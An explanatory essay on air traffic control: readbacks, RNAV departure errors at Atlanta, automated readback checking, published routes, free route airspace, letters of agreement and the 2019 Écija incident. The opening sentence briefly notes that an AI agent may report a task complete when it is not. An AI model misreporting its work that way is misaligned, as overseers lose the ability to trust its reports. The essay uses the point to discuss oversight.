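A correct readback shows that the pilot received the instruction, but not that the pilot set up the aircraft to follow it. Similarly, an AI agent's report that a task is complete doesn't establish that it is.

Many aircraft leaving Atlanta, for example, fly area navigation (RNAV) departures, in which the flight computer steers the aircraft along a series of named points from the runway onwards. The crew must enter the right departure and the right runway. When the runway changed shortly before take-off, some crews left the old one in the computer. They could then read back the new runway correctly, take off from it, and turn towards the route for the old one.

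The Flight Safety Foundation's report on an aviation symposium in April 2010 gives 13 such wrong turns in 250,000 departures, or about one in 19,000. A Delta captain who had worked on introducing the procedures said nobody had expected entering the correct runway to be the main obstacle. A representative of the controllers' union said Atlanta's tower controllers kept aircraft on their frequency for longer after takeoff and checked that they turned the right way. He also said that most errors with such procedures led to gradual conflicts that controllers could manage.

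Atlanta also used a take-off clearance that named the first point on the route, such as "RNAV to FUTBL, cleared for takeoff, Runway 27R". If the crew's computer shows a different first point, they can notice the mismatch before take-off. The runway number alone is a weaker check, because the crew can read it off the sign beside the runway or repeat it from the radio without looking at the computer.

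This check works only if somebody compares the name with the screen, and a pilot can repeat "FUTBL" just as automatically as "two seven right". A controller could make the crew look by asking them to state the first point without supplying it, but this would add a question and an answer to every departure. At 2.8 seconds per transmission, the extra exchange would take nearly 400 hours over 250,000 departures, or about 30 hours for each of the 13 wrong turns. Adding "RNAV to FUTBL" to the clearance and readback takes little more than two seconds per departure, or about 12 hours for each wrong turn. That may be time well spent if a wrong turn could take one aircraft towards another that has just left a parallel runway. The Foundation's account doesn't compare the number of errors with and without the extra words, so their effect is unknown.

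In April 2010, only Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth used this wording, as a trial for possible use across the United States. LaGuardia in New York had just introduced a similar departure but kept the ordinary clearance, which gave the runway and permission to take off. Delta sent its crews a bulletin warning them of the difference, which had existed between airports for three years. A pilot who relied on hearing the first point at Atlanta would have had to remember to check it at LaGuardia.

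On the airport surface and in the air, the final check is still to watch what the aircraft does. This check always comes late, because the display cannot show a wrong turn until the turn has begun, and an aircraft climbing out at 180 knots covers a nautical mile every 20 seconds. Naming the route point before take-off allows part of the check to happen earlier, while the aircraft is standing still and the crew can correct the computer.

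### Letting a computer listen to the readback

Because the expected reply is so regular, a computer can try to check the actual one too. Chen and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation that works for the FAA, designed a system that does this for airport towers. Speech recognition software turns both sides of the exchange into text. A second program looks for the call sign and command phrases such as "cleared to land" or "hold short", followed by a runway or taxiway. The system pairs each instruction with its reply, compares them, and alerts the controller if something is wrong or missing.

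Fixed wording helps the program because the vocabulary is small, the phrases recur, and a phrase such as "cleared to land" makes the next words easier to predict. The best version, trained on 127 hours of air traffic recordings, got 15 percent of controllers' words and 32 percent of pilots' words wrong. A general English model without that training got 29 and 61 percent wrong. Picking out the instructions was easier than getting every word right. The software correctly recognised 96 percent of controllers' instructions to hold short (stop before a runway or taxiway) and 88 percent of pilots' readbacks of them.

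Pilots were harder for the software to understand partly because they often left out the command phrase and gave only the runway or taxiway. A human controller can infer the missing words from context, but the software used the phrase as a main clue to what the pilot was talking about. Wording that is redundant between two people may therefore be necessary when a machine has to check it. Background noise and abrupt speech also made pilots harder to understand, and the study does not separate these effects from that of the missing phrases.

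The software had more trouble with call signs than with instructions. It identified 79 percent of the call signs spoken by controllers and 63 percent of those spoken by pilots. The researchers considered using timing instead, because the pilot who spoke immediately after an instruction was the one it was meant for more than 99 percent of the time. But this method would fail when the wrong pilot answers, as when flight 1018 accepted the clearance for flight 218.

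The team then tested a simple alert on 220 instructions to hold short of a runway. The software was meant to raise an alert whenever the pilot's readback left out the words "hold short", the runway, or both. By that standard, 199 readbacks were complete and 21 were not. The software would have raised false alerts on 18 of the complete readbacks and missed two of the incomplete ones, an error rate of about 9 percent in each group. About half of all its alerts would have been false.

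The proportion of false alerts would be much higher in ordinary use, because the test counted incomplete readbacks, which are far more common than wrong ones. Cardosi's tower tapes had about 114 readbacks an hour, and one in 290 was wrong. At the error rates measured in the test, the system would give the controller roughly ten false alerts an hour and detect a real error about once every three hours. With about thirty false alerts for every real error detected, the controller would be likely to start ignoring them. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9 percent to about 0.3 percent for true alerts to be as common as false ones.

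These accuracy figures are dated, and they came from software that was old even then. Chen and colleagues chose a speech recognition engine that was convenient to adapt, and noted that better ones existed. In a first trial with neural networks trained on the same recordings, word errors fell by 20 percent for controllers and 10 percent for pilots. But better recognition does not determine which differences deserve an alert. Even with perfect recognition, the simple rule would have flagged 21 of the 220 readbacks, which the researchers thought too many for daily work. A system could instead learn the rule from past exchanges, but if it treats every uncorrected difference as acceptable, it will also learn to accept the errors that controllers missed.

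Ten retired controllers advised the team on the display. They rejected having the system suggest what to say, because that took too much of the decision away from the controller. They liked having it wait before giving an alert, in case the controller was already correcting the pilot. In the hold-short test, nine pilots mentioned neither the instruction nor the runway, and controllers corrected five of them without help. A delay would have avoided those five unnecessary alerts, but the other four warnings would have come later, with the aircraft closer to the runway.

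## Using published routes to replace repeated instructions

Every instruction requires a transmission, a readback and a check, so a controller can also save time by giving fewer instructions. Published routes make this possible near airports. A standard departure leads from the runway to the en route network, and a standard arrival from that network towards the runway. Each route's chart shows a line through named points, some with altitude or speed limits such as "at or above 11,000 feet" or "250 knots". Once the crew has loaded the route into the flight computer, the controller and the pilot both know where the aircraft will turn.

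Without such a route, controllers steer each aircraft by assigning it headings, which is called vectoring. In *RNAV Near-Term Terminal Procedures Development*, Becher and Formosa describe a period when controllers vectored most arrivals from the edge of approach airspace to the final approach. This made flight times and paths vary widely, probably in part because each turn had to wait until the controller was free to speak.

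### One arrival handled both ways

A hypothetical jet enters approach airspace at 11,000 feet and needs two turns, two speed reductions and a descent before its final approach. The table counts the radio messages sent by the controller and the pilot.

| Step | Turn by turn | On a published arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot checks in, controller answers, pilot replies | 3 | 3 |
| First turn, with a descent to 7,000 feet | 2 | 0 |
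| Slow to 210 knots | 2 | 0 |
| Second turn, with a descent to 4,000 feet | 2 | 0 |
| Slow to 170 knots | 2 | 0 |
| Clearance for the final approach | 2 | 2 |
| Change to the tower's frequency | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 7 |

On the published arrival, the controller answers the pilot's first call with "descend via the RIVER ONE arrival", and the pilot reads the remaining instructions from the chart. Giving each instruction separately would take close to the 14.7 messages per aircraft that Prinzo and colleagues counted in approach control. At 2.8 seconds a message, the published route cuts airtime from about 42 seconds to 20.

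A route saves the most messages when aircraft already arrive well spaced, because each speed instruction the controller gives to adjust spacing adds two messages, the instruction and its readback. One such instruction brings the total to nine messages and cuts the saving from 53 to 40 percent. A second cuts it to 27 percent.

Using a route name also makes each readback more important. A crew that loads the wrong route or enters the wrong runway in the computer may make several wrong turns, whereas mishearing a heading causes only one.

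### How much talk the routes saved at Atlanta

Smith (2005), in *Impact of RNAV terminal procedures on controller workload*, analysed voice communications at Atlanta for the tower, departure and approach controllers, measuring how many communications each position required and how much and what kind of information they carried. With area navigation (RNAV) routes, two-way communications fell by up to 40 percent and the information required fell by up to 50 percent.

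A trade press report, AIN's *En route and terminal RNP coming for U.S* (2006), divides the gain differently, with up to 40 percent fewer communications for departures and up to 50 percent fewer for arrivals. Approach controllers could well have gained most, since arrivals usually need more turns and speed changes. But AIN's 50 percent refers to communications and Smith's refers to information, so AIN may have mixed up two results. Tower controllers probably gained least. They give few headings to begin with, and at Atlanta the take-off clearance grew longer because it included the first point on the route.

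Neither source gives an average, and one can't be calculated from "up to 40 percent", which could describe one position on its best day. If approach controllers saved 40 percent on average, the airtime per aircraft in the FAA's recordings would fall from about 42 seconds to 25, and the frequency would be in use 29 percent of the time instead of 48. The real average saving is presumably lower.

The 50 percent figure also looks like a best case because headings, speeds and altitudes made up only 59 percent of the items in Prinzo's approach recordings. To halve the information, a route would have to replace about 85 percent of those items, leaving few for adjusting the spacing between aircraft.

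Other attempts to measure the effect have not settled its size. Robinson, DeArmon and Becher (2002) presented their study of radio communication and airport capacity, *Benefits of RNAV terminal procedures*, as a first step. Gonzalez and Kondo (2013) wrote in *Voice communication benefits from RNAV/RNP in en route and terminal environments* that researchers had measured savings in distance and fuel but still lacked metrics for the effect on controllers. The claim is odd given Smith's earlier study, which also came from MITRE, but it suggests that Smith's counts had not become a standard measure. Gonzalez and Kondo proposed using speech recognition to find the relevant exchanges in old recordings and matching them with radar tracks.

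Before-and-after comparisons need care even with good recordings, because airports often change several things at once. In *Improving Flight Efficiency Through Terminal Area RNAV*, Sprong, Haltli and colleagues studied new arrival routes at Las Vegas. They could not simply compare these with the old arrivals because the flight paths had also been redesigned, so they had to separate the two effects statistically.

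### Why new routes let more aircraft depart

Mayer and Sprong, in *Improving Terminal Operations*, studied departure routes that Dallas/Fort Worth introduced in September 2005 and Atlanta in April 2006. They estimated that Dallas could handle 11 more departures an hour and Atlanta 10, gains that came from a separation rule rather than from shorter conversations.

Before the change, aircraft from each group of runways followed a single path for about five nautical miles. Controllers usually had to keep them three miles apart, which meant one take-off every 60 to 70 seconds. The new routes split soon after take-off. If two successive aircraft take different branches, the second can start its take-off roll once the first is airborne and 6,000 feet ahead. This reduces the time between take-offs to between 40 and 50 seconds.

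The paper is unclear on whether the gain is per runway or for the whole airport. The abstract gives it as about ten departures "per hour and runway", but the discussion of Dallas refers to the airport. A rough calculation fits the per-runway reading better. If half the gaps on a runway shrink from 65 seconds to 45, departures rise from 55 an hour to 65.

Mayer and Sprong's model assumed that workload would not delay take-off clearances and that controllers could put 80 percent of the aircraft waiting at the front in the best order. They later checked its predictions against radar data on nearly 6,000 gaps between departures at Dallas and nearly 3,000 at Atlanta. Two months after the change, the number of short gaps was about what the model had predicted. The tower controllers had therefore kept up with the faster pace, at least in the good weather on the days sampled.

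The departure controller then receives ten more aircraft on top of 55, an 18 percent increase that uses up part of any time the routes save on each aircraft. A gain in runway capacity can therefore add to the controller's workload.

The routes did help by making flights predictable. On straight segments, most aircraft that followed them stayed within 0.4 nautical miles of the line, close enough for two branches to fit inside the airports' existing noise limits. AIN also reports that en route controllers at Atlanta learned to trust where departing aircraft would reach them. The controllers let more of these aircraft keep climbing instead of stopping them at 10,000 feet, which presumably saved another instruction for each.

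### Why routes also save thought

Controllers also have to predict where aircraft will go, and the radio savings don't measure that work. Davison and Hansman, in *Use of Structure as a Basis for Abstraction in Air Traffic Control*, give 15 aircraft as a normal upper limit for a sector. Fifteen aircraft form 105 pairs, any of which might conflict. A controller who compared every pair every 30 seconds would have to make 3.5 comparisons a second. Davison and Hansman infer that controllers must be organising the traffic in some simpler way.

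In *The Impact of Structure on Cognitive Complexity in Air Traffic Control*, Histon (2002) used interviews and traffic data to identify three simplifications that controllers use, namely standard flows, critical points and groupings. Histon and Hansman (2008) added a fourth, responsibility, in *Mitigating Complexity in Air Traffic Control*.

A standard flow is a line of aircraft following the same path. If aircraft A is safely ahead of B, and B is safely ahead of C, the controller can usually ignore the pair A and C. With 15 aircraft, that leaves 14 neighbouring pairs to watch instead of all 105 possible pairs. The controller also knows where each aircraft will turn and which instructions it will probably need, so an aircraft that misses a turn is easy to notice.

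Critical points are the places where flows merge or cross. The controller can compare when each aircraft will reach the point instead of projecting two whole paths. One controller told Histon and Hansman that an aircraft with unfamiliar conflict points was harder to handle, and that several of them made the problem worse.

Controllers can group aircraft that have something in common, such as those at the altitudes reserved for one direction of travel. Boston controllers also grouped aircraft by type, because older jets descended more slowly than new ones. Controllers can also leave out work that is someone else's responsibility. For example, they can sometimes make a pilot responsible for keeping clear of another aircraft.

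Histon and Hansman suggest that, with these simplifications, the difficulty a controller perceives grows roughly in proportion to the number of aircraft rather than to its square. This is a rough argument, not a measurement, and it works best for aircraft flying in line. Where flows cross, the controller still has to find a gap for each aircraft.

Controllers seem to value the routes for this reason. Davison and Hansman watched controllers at Boston's approach facility and studied radar tracks and 13 hours of voice commands. The controllers mostly kept aircraft on the recommended routes, although they did not have to. One said that leaving the routes created a "snowball effect", because the new path broke other restrictions and the controller had to coordinate with colleagues. The controllers also chose to assign altitudes in whole thousands of feet and usually gave arriving aircraft the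 same speed, 170 knots, except when they needed to open or close a gap.

### Two experiments on the controller's mental model

Histon and Hansman then tested whether routes make conflicts easier to find. They defined the "order" of a controller's mental model as the number of dimensions it needs. If two lines of aircraft cross at a fixed point, the controller only has to predict when aircraft will reach it, so the order is one. If conflicts can occur anywhere in an area, the controller has to predict two coordinates and a time, so the order is three.

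Twelve MIT graduate students watched simulated aircraft cross a radar screen from left to right or bottom to top, all at the same altitude. They pressed a key when they saw that two would come too close. Every student saw three scenarios, each with 52 aircraft and six such conflicts.

| Scenario | Arrangement | Where conflicts could occur | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Two single-file flows | At one crossing | 1 |
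| Line | One flow crossing aircraft that were spread out | Along one path | 2 |
| Area | Both sets of aircraft spread out | Across an area | 3 |

Participants spotted conflicts earliest in the point scenario and latest in the area scenario, and the differences between all three scenarios were statistically significant. They also missed more conflicts and raised more false alarms in the area scenario than in the point scenario. About 90 percent called the area scenario the hardest. Half said it had too many aircraft, although it had the same number as the others.

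The results are clear, but the task was narrow: participants had to detect conflicts but not resolve them, and the simulation ran at 50 times normal speed. The measures of early detection and missed conflicts also overlap, because a missed conflict counted as zero seconds of warning. No qualified controllers took part. A controller who has worked in the same sector for years might handle scattered traffic better, or might rely even more on familiar flows.

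Another experiment tested when people use a route and when they abandon it. Ten students and four trainee controllers managed 84 simulated aircraft in two flows that merged into one. They had to keep aircraft at least five miles apart, send them out ten miles apart at 300 knots, and offer shortcuts when they could.

With fewer than about six aircraft on the screen, participants gave many of them shortcuts. Between eight and 15, about 60 percent of aircraft stayed on the route and no more than 15 percent got a shortcut. Above ten aircraft, more than a third flew farther than the route required because participants turned them aside to make room. Separation errors also rose sharply, and above 14 aircraft, an average of at least one pair was too close at any given moment.

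Histon and Hansman interpret these changes as shifts between ways of working. Controllers treat aircraft individually in light traffic, rely on the routes in moderate traffic, and have to break up the flows when the routes are congested. The experiment supports that description, but it does not show how much capacity the route added, because nobody managed the same traffic without it. At the required ten-mile spacing, the route could hold only about nine aircraft, so participants would have had to move some of the others off it however well they understood the traffic.

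### How routes fail

An aircraft can follow the path of a published route and still miss its required altitudes or speeds. A descending jet tends to gain speed, so a crew that meets a low altitude limit at a point may reach it too fast. The controller then has to notice the error, correct that aircraft, and perhaps slow the one behind it. Some departures at Atlanta are for jets only, and crews that cannot accelerate to 250 knots must tell both the tower and the departure controller.

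Small differences in wording can also change which limits apply. "Climb via" means the pilot must follow the altitude limits published for the departure. "Climb and maintain" gives only the altitude to reach, and under FAA rules it cancels any earlier altitude limits that the controller doesn't repeat. To keep those limits but stop the climb at 10,000 feet, the controller has to say "climb via" the departure, "except maintain one zero thousand". A pilot who misunderstands may level off needlessly or climb through a limit that keeps the aircraft below other traffic, and even a correct readback may not reveal the mistake.

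If the controller turns an aircraft off the route to adjust the spacing, the pilot also needs to know where to rejoin and which limits then apply, so one interruption can require more instructions than the initial heading.

Some aircraft cannot fly a published route. When Mayer and Sprong did their analysis, about 84 percent of departures at Dallas could use the new routes, and some combinations of equipped and unequipped aircraft needed gaps of 100 to 110 seconds. In their model, the routes added 11 departures an hour with this mix and as many as 20 with every aircraft equipped, so almost half the possible benefit depended on equipping the remaining 16 percent. Atlanta had a similar share of equipped aircraft, but its route geometry allowed mixed traffic to fly without extra spacing. A route system can therefore tolerate exceptions if its designers allow for them.

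Weather is harder to design around, because it can close a route to everyone at once. Histon and Hansman use the term "system shock" for a sudden change, such as an unexpected thunderstorm, that makes the normal routes unusable. Controllers then have to handle each aircraft individually, even though there may be too many to handle that way. They lose the simpler mental picture just as they have to start giving turns, altitudes and speeds again.

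Radio use can rise abruptly when a published route closes. In the worked example, an aircraft on the published arrival needed seven messages. If one aircraft arrives every 45 seconds, the frequency is in use about 44 percent of the time. If a storm closes the route and each aircraft needs 15 messages, use rises to 93 percent, not counting pilots' requests for ways around the weather. A controller who takes on more traffic because the routes save time therefore has less spare capacity to handle a closure. Traffic managers would have to reduce arrivals before the storm reaches the route.

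Returning to individual instructions is safer when traffic is light. An FAA notice limited new departure routes at Atlanta to between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. At night, controllers instead gave headings to reduce noise.

### What happened when Europe removed fixed routes

European free route airspace is a useful test of the argument for routes, because airlines there choose their own path through the upper airspace instead of following fixed airways. A 2014 EU regulation set a deadline of January 2022 for ending the fixed-route system above about 9,000 metres.

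Free routing is mainly a test of how much published routes reduce the controller's mental work, because much of the saving in radio calls remains without them. The crew still files a path before the flight, and the aircraft's computer still follows it without a heading from the controller at every turn. But the controller no longer has a familiar set of places where aircraft are likely to conflict.

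In simulations, removing the airways had mixed effects on controllers' work, despite the mental benefit they provide. Straighter paths can reduce the number of actions controllers take to prevent conflicts, but they spread those actions over a larger area. Nava Gaxiola (2018) studied free routing across all of Europe's upper airspace and explained that conflicts could arise anywhere instead of mostly at known crossings. Each conflict might therefore take more effort to resolve.

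The two effects can cancel out. If the number of conflicts falls by 20 percent but each takes 25 percent longer to resolve, the total time spent on conflicts stays the same. Histon and Hansman's experiment could not show this because every scenario had six conflicts, which isolated the difficulty of finding conflicts in scattered traffic from any reduction in their number that scattering might cause.

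New tools also complicate the comparison. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the EU's air traffic research programme, said that controllers in free route airspace needed better coordination tools, partly because conflicts near sector boundaries could be difficult. Early results from one of its exercises indicated that longer-range planning and conflict detection tools helped controllers manage. In another exercise, held in Geneva in February 2016, controllers handled simulated French, Italian and Swiss traffic with advanced tools that predicted each aircraft's path. The Joint Undertaking judged free routing feasible there, but only above a minimum altitude.

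None of these exercises measured workload in a working sector before and after it lost its fixed routes, but they are evidence against the strongest claim for routes, that controllers cannot manage heavy traffic without them. In the upper airspace, where many aircraft cruise level, software can do some of the predicting that familiar airways used to make easy. The minimum altitude in the Geneva exercise suggests this is harder lower down, where more aircraft are climbing and descending. Near the runway, arrivals have to merge into a line whatever paths they took to get there.

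## Handing aircraft over under standing agreements

Before an aircraft crosses into the next sector, the receiving controller needs to know which target on the display it is, when it will arrive, at what level, and what instructions the pilot is still following. Responsibility for keeping the aircraft clear of others must also pass from one controller to the other at a definite moment. A letter of agreement settles most of this in advance for every flight that behaves as expected.

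### What a letter fixes

ICAO gives only limited guidance on letters of agreement, according to *Letters of Agreement between ATS Units*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary. *Common Format Letter of Agreement between ATS Units* (Cojocariu, 2019) is a template written for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe. The main letter gives the horizontal and vertical limits of each unit's area. One annex lists the routes that cross the boundary, the reference point both units use on each route, and the levels at which flights may cross. Other annexes set out where control passes from one unit to the other, where the pilot changes frequency, and what the units do if their telephone lines fail.

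American letters of agreement are narrower, because the FAA's *Letters of Agreement (LOA)*, part of its order for facility managers, limits each one to a single subject or purpose. A letter that delegates airspace must describe the area, the conditions for using it, and the points for handoff and release.

Much of the saving comes from the assumptions a letter allows each side to make. Under the European template, the receiving controller can assume that an aircraft will be level at the agreed altitude when it crosses the boundary, unless told that it is climbing or descending. The transferring controller can assume that the pilot has contacted the next unit unless that unit reports otherwise. A unit that cannot accept a flight on the agreed terms must say so and state the terms it can accept. A transferring unit that wants a different route, point or level must ask for approval.

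The template also defines "releases", which let the receiving unit climb, descend or turn an aircraft before taking control of it. A release for a turn allows a turn of up to 45 degrees. Within its own area, the transferring unit stays responsible for keeping the aircraft clear of traffic that the receiving unit does not know about.

### The same handoff by voice and in silence

Suppose United 56 is at flight level 330 and will cross from unit A to unit B over the point DEPOT at 14:20. If the units do not exchange data automatically, A's controller telephones B's with an estimate no more than 30 minutes before the crossing. A gives the call sign, and B replies with the aircraft type and destination, which shows that B has the flight plan. A then gives the radar code, the time over DEPOT and the level, and both controllers end the call with their initials. Nearer the boundary, A calls again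 to identify the aircraft and pass on any heading, speed or level the pilot is maintaining. Once B agrees to take the aircraft, A tells the pilot to change frequency.

Under an agreement for silent transfer, controllers hand over an aircraft without telephoning each other. A's computer sends the estimate and B's computer acknowledges it, using message formats that EUROCONTROL (2025) sets out in a draft specification. A's controller checks that the spacing meets the conditions in the letter and tells the pilot to change frequency. The pilot then calls B's controller.

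The template allows this only when successive aircraft are at least an agreed distance apart and the gap is constant or growing. *ATC Unit Coordination*, also on SKYbrary, gives the example of two aircraft that cross the boundary at the same point and level, at least 10 nautical miles apart, and then diverge. Distance alone would not be enough, because if the following aircraft is 30 knots faster on the same path, a 10-mile gap shrinks to 5 miles in ten minutes, and the next controller receives a conflict without warning.

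For silent transfer, the template also requires a direct voice line between the units that connects within two seconds 99 percent of the time, and radar coverage that overlaps by 30 nautical miles. The receiving controller can end silent transfers at any time, normally with some notice, and the units then go back to calling each other.

### How much telephone time this saves

Neither Cojocariu nor the FAA's orders give a figure for the calls or time saved, and there seems to be no published count of calls before and after a letter took effect. As a rough estimate, the two calls about United 56 would take around eight short messages, or 22 seconds at the average length of a radio transmission. Each aircraft both enters and leaves a sector, so full voice coordination would take about 45 seconds per aircraft, more than the 28 seconds of radio time that Prinzo and colleagues reported for en route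 control.

The FAA's recordings from 2003 to 2006 contain about 0.75 landline messages per aircraft, whereas coordinating entirely by voice would take about 16. The recordings miss some coordination, because controllers at neighbouring desks can talk without a landline. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that most American handoffs already went through without a call. If so, new agreements would save little telephone time, except at boundaries where controllers still call often.

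### Reporting only what is missing

The FAA's *Transfer of Radar Identification*, a section of the controllers' handbook, requires the transferring controller to give the receiving controller any relevant information that is not in the data block or available flight data, unless a letter of agreement or facility directive covers it. Examples include an assigned heading, a speed restriction, or a deviation from the cleared route.

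The handbook also lets controllers shorten the handoffs they still make by voice. The controller normally gives the aircraft's position relative to a reference point, call sign, altitude and any other important information, in that order. The controller can leave out the distance from the reference point if the receiving controller's display already shows the full data block, and the altitude if a directive ensures that the receiving controller will know it.

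The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A01H0002* describes a handover that needed a call. Continental 18 was passing from Moncton's airspace to Gander's at flight level 350, which was not a normal level for its direction. The Moncton controller gave the level, said it was "wrong way", and explained that turbulence was the reason. The Gander controller could then plan for an aircraft at a level where traffic usually flew the other way.

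Leaving out the normal case works only if both controllers agree on what is normal. Jamaica presented a paper on this problem to a regional group that reviews cases of aircraft at unexpected heights (ICAO, *Coordination Errors Occasioned by Incorrect Interpretation of Operational Letter of Agreement*, 2019). If an AI agent reported only deviations from its plan, its supervisor would likewise need to have the same plan in mind.

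### The fourth line of the data block

Controllers can also handle many exceptions without a call. On American en route displays, the data block has a fourth line where controllers can type coded instructions and requests. The entries below follow the handbook's rules but use invented values.

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H080 | Assigned heading of 080 degrees |
| H080, then a point or route | Heading 080 until the aircraft can navigate to the point or joins the route |
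| S250 | Assigned speed of 250 knots |
| S250+ or S250- | At least 250 knots, or at most 250 knots |
| M78 | Assigned speed of Mach 0.78 (78 percent of the speed of sound), also with + or - |
| DL, DR, DN, DE, DS or DW | May deviate around weather to the left, right, north, east, south or west |
| D020-050 | May deviate between headings 020 and 050 |
| DR/F | May deviate right, then fly direct to the next point in the flight plan |
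| RQ370 | Requests flight level 370 |
| RQ/DEPOT | Requests a route change to DEPOT |
| CELNAV | May practise celestial navigation within 30 nautical miles of the route |

Suppose United 56 arrives with "H250 S280-" on its fourth line. This means the pilot is flying an assigned heading of 250 degrees, roughly west-southwest, at no more than 280 knots. The receiving controller knows that the aircraft will stay on that heading until someone clears it to do something else, and that a faster aircraft behind it might catch up. Without the codes, the transferring controller would have to call with the heading and speed.

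A small difference in a code can change what the receiving controller has to do. With "DR/F", the pilot can deviate to the right of the weather and then fly to the next point without another clearance. With "DR" alone, the receiving controller must also clear the pilot back to the route and check the readback.

Controllers may type free text in the fourth line for their own team, but they must remove it before starting the transfer so that the next controller doesn't have to guess whether an unfamiliar abbreviation is an instruction or a private note. A letter of agreement or facility directive can add codes, but controllers must send anything else another way. They also must not use the remarks on a flight progress strip (the record kept for each flight) to pass control information when they should be calling, according to a copy of the handbook's text on PointSixtyFive, a website for controllers.

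A receiving controller who accepts a handoff also acknowledges the information in the fourth line. This removes the need for a readback and the risk of mishearing, but the transferring controller can't tell whether the other controller checked the codes or accepted the handoff out of habit. The receiving controller is responsible for speaking up if a code is unclear or needs to change.

### Passing an aircraft through a third sector

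Controllers can also use the data block to arrange a climb through a sector whose controller never speaks to the pilot. The FAA gives the example of aircraft leaving El Paso for Roswell that have requested flight level 280 or above. The sector 20 controller clears the aircraft to flight level 270 and starts a handoff to sector 63. The sector 63 controller accepts the handoff, enters an altitude in the data block, and starts a handoff to sector 23.

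When the sector 20 controller sees both the new altitude and the second handoff, they clear the pilot to that altitude. Once sector 23 accepts the aircraft, the sector 20 controller sends the pilot straight to sector 23's frequency. The sector 63 controller approves the climb but doesn't have to answer the pilot's first call or give a frequency change, which saves them about five radio messages, or 14 seconds, at the message counts used earlier.

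The controllers must agree on this sequence beforehand in a facility directive. Any deviation from it cancels the procedure for that flight, and they must then coordinate by voice. They therefore avoid voice coordination only if all three do their parts in order, and sector 63's controller relies on a colleague to tell the pilot to climb.

### When the controllers have to talk

A controller accepts a handoff based on what the data block shows at that moment. If the transferring controller then changes the heading, the aircraft will no longer arrive as expected. The FAA therefore requires the transferring controller to get spoken approval before changing the flight path, altitude, speed or data block once a handoff has begun, unless the controllers have made other arrangements or a letter of agreement or directive allows the change.

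Some warnings in the data block also require a call. The transferring controller must call before passing control of an aircraft marked CST, FAIL, NONE, IF, NT or TRK. The receiving controller must call before accepting one marked DATA, CST, NONE or OLD. AMB and NT alert the receiving controller that the position given by the other facility's computer doesn't match the position on their own system or the actual target, so an automatic transfer could leave the controllers talking about different aircraft.

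Even a valid electronic handoff does not change the pilot's frequency. In one incident investigated by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, a controller had accepted American 951 electronically and called its pilot twice. The pilot did not reply because the previous controller had not yet told him or her to change frequency. That controller had also been dealing with another pilot who was confused about which of two flight plans was active.

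### A permitted turn near Écija

On 16 July 2019, two Boeing 737s came too close south of Écija, Spain, after controllers had transferred both early. An Air Europa flight was heading south to Málaga, and a Ryanair flight west to Seville. The timeline comes from the Spanish Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission's *Accident on 16 July 2019 involving a Boeing 737-800 aircraft*.

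| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:07:16 | Málaga approach calls the Seville en route controller about a runway change; they talk for 30 seconds |
| 13:08:32 | The en route controller transfers Air Europa to Málaga, about 15 nautical miles before the boundary |
| 13:09:25 | Málaga turns Air Europa 74 degrees towards the west |
| 13:10:06 | The en route controller clears Ryanair to a level below Air Europa and transfers it to Seville approach, about 20 nautical miles before the boundary |
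| 13:10:33 | The conflict alert activates |
| 13:10:41 | Málaga telephones a sector that Ryanair had left about five minutes earlier |
| 13:11:17 | The aircraft pass 1.3 nautical miles apart at the same level |

The minimum separation there was 3 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The en route controller had maintained the vertical separation by letting Ryanair descend only as Air Europa left the levels below it. When Ryanair crossed the path that Air Europa had been following, the controller thought the conflict was over, but Air Europa had already begun its turn.

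The letter between the units allowed Málaga to order that turn. Under it, transferring communications also transferred control, and the receiving unit could then descend or turn an arriving aircraft. But the en route controller remained responsible for separation inside his own area, so he still had to keep Air Europa clear of other traffic there, although he could no longer speak to its pilot. The Málaga controller had not noticed Ryanair, which his display showed in white, like other traffic that did not normally concern him.

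The Commission attributed the incident to the early transfer of Ryanair and called the letter a contributing factor. That ranking is reasonable, because the en route controller still had 20 miles in which to keep Ryanair on his frequency and his sector was at only 40 percent of capacity. But the letter made the mistake easier, because it let each controller change the situation the other was relying on without telling him.

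The controllers had spoken by telephone earlier, but according to the Commission's summary of the call, they discussed only which runway to use, not the extra space Málaga needed between arrivals because of the runway change. The Málaga controller had standing permission to turn aircraft, so he had no obvious reason to mention that he might do so. When the alert came, he called the wrong sector, which delayed his message to the controllers concerned by 15 seconds.

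Enaire, which runs both units, changed the letter in December 2019 so that control passed at the boundary. Málaga could still turn aircraft before they reached it, but the Commission said a limit of 45 degrees now applied. The definition it quotes from the letter doesn't include that limit, although EUROCONTROL's template does. The Commission calculated that even a 45-degree turn would have brought the aircraft within 1.17 nautical miles of each other horizontally. It recommended that neither unit turn aircraft outside its own area without coordinating first.

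This is close to a rule quoted in PointSixtyFive's *Transfer of Control and Communications*, under which the accepting unit needs approval to alter a clearance before the transfer point. Each early turn would require a call, and at Écija the call would have come while Málaga's controllers were dealing with a blocked runway. There would be fewer calls if the transferring controller reported only aircraft that were not free to turn, but he would have to foresee the problem, which the en route controller at Écija failed to do.

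### Calls that controllers did not make

Standing agreements can also fail when controllers don't apply the exceptions. *Conflicts with Adjacent Sectors*, another SKYbrary article, says controllers may forget a required call, be too busy to make it, or decide the situation looks safe. They may also miss the conflicting aircraft because its label is dark grey on a black screen.

An internal procedure at Jacksonville Center in Florida worked much like a letter of agreement between two areas of the same facility. Northbound aircraft had to cross at even altitudes and southbound aircraft at odd ones, and controllers had to call for approval to use any other altitude. An FAA investigation found at least 43 cases between February 2016 and June 2018 in which controllers had not made the required calls (Department of Transportation, 2018). Interviewees said that most controllers did call when the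 colleague who had been reporting the lapses was on duty.

In April 2017, that colleague saw a WestJet flight approaching his sector at 39,000 feet, the wrong altitude under the procedure, and on course to conflict with one of his own aircraft. By his account, he waited for the other controller to call, and the conflict alert activated before either of them acted. He then turned his aircraft, and the other controller had the WestJet flight descend. The other controller should have called, but the conflict was already visible on the display, and the colleague could have used the time he spent waiting to resolve it.

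Outdated agreements can cause similar problems, which is one reason the FAA requires managers to review letters at least once a year and whenever relevant procedures change. However, clear cases of an old letter causing an incident are hard to find. The letter at Écija had been in force for less than 14 months, so its terms were a bigger problem than its age.

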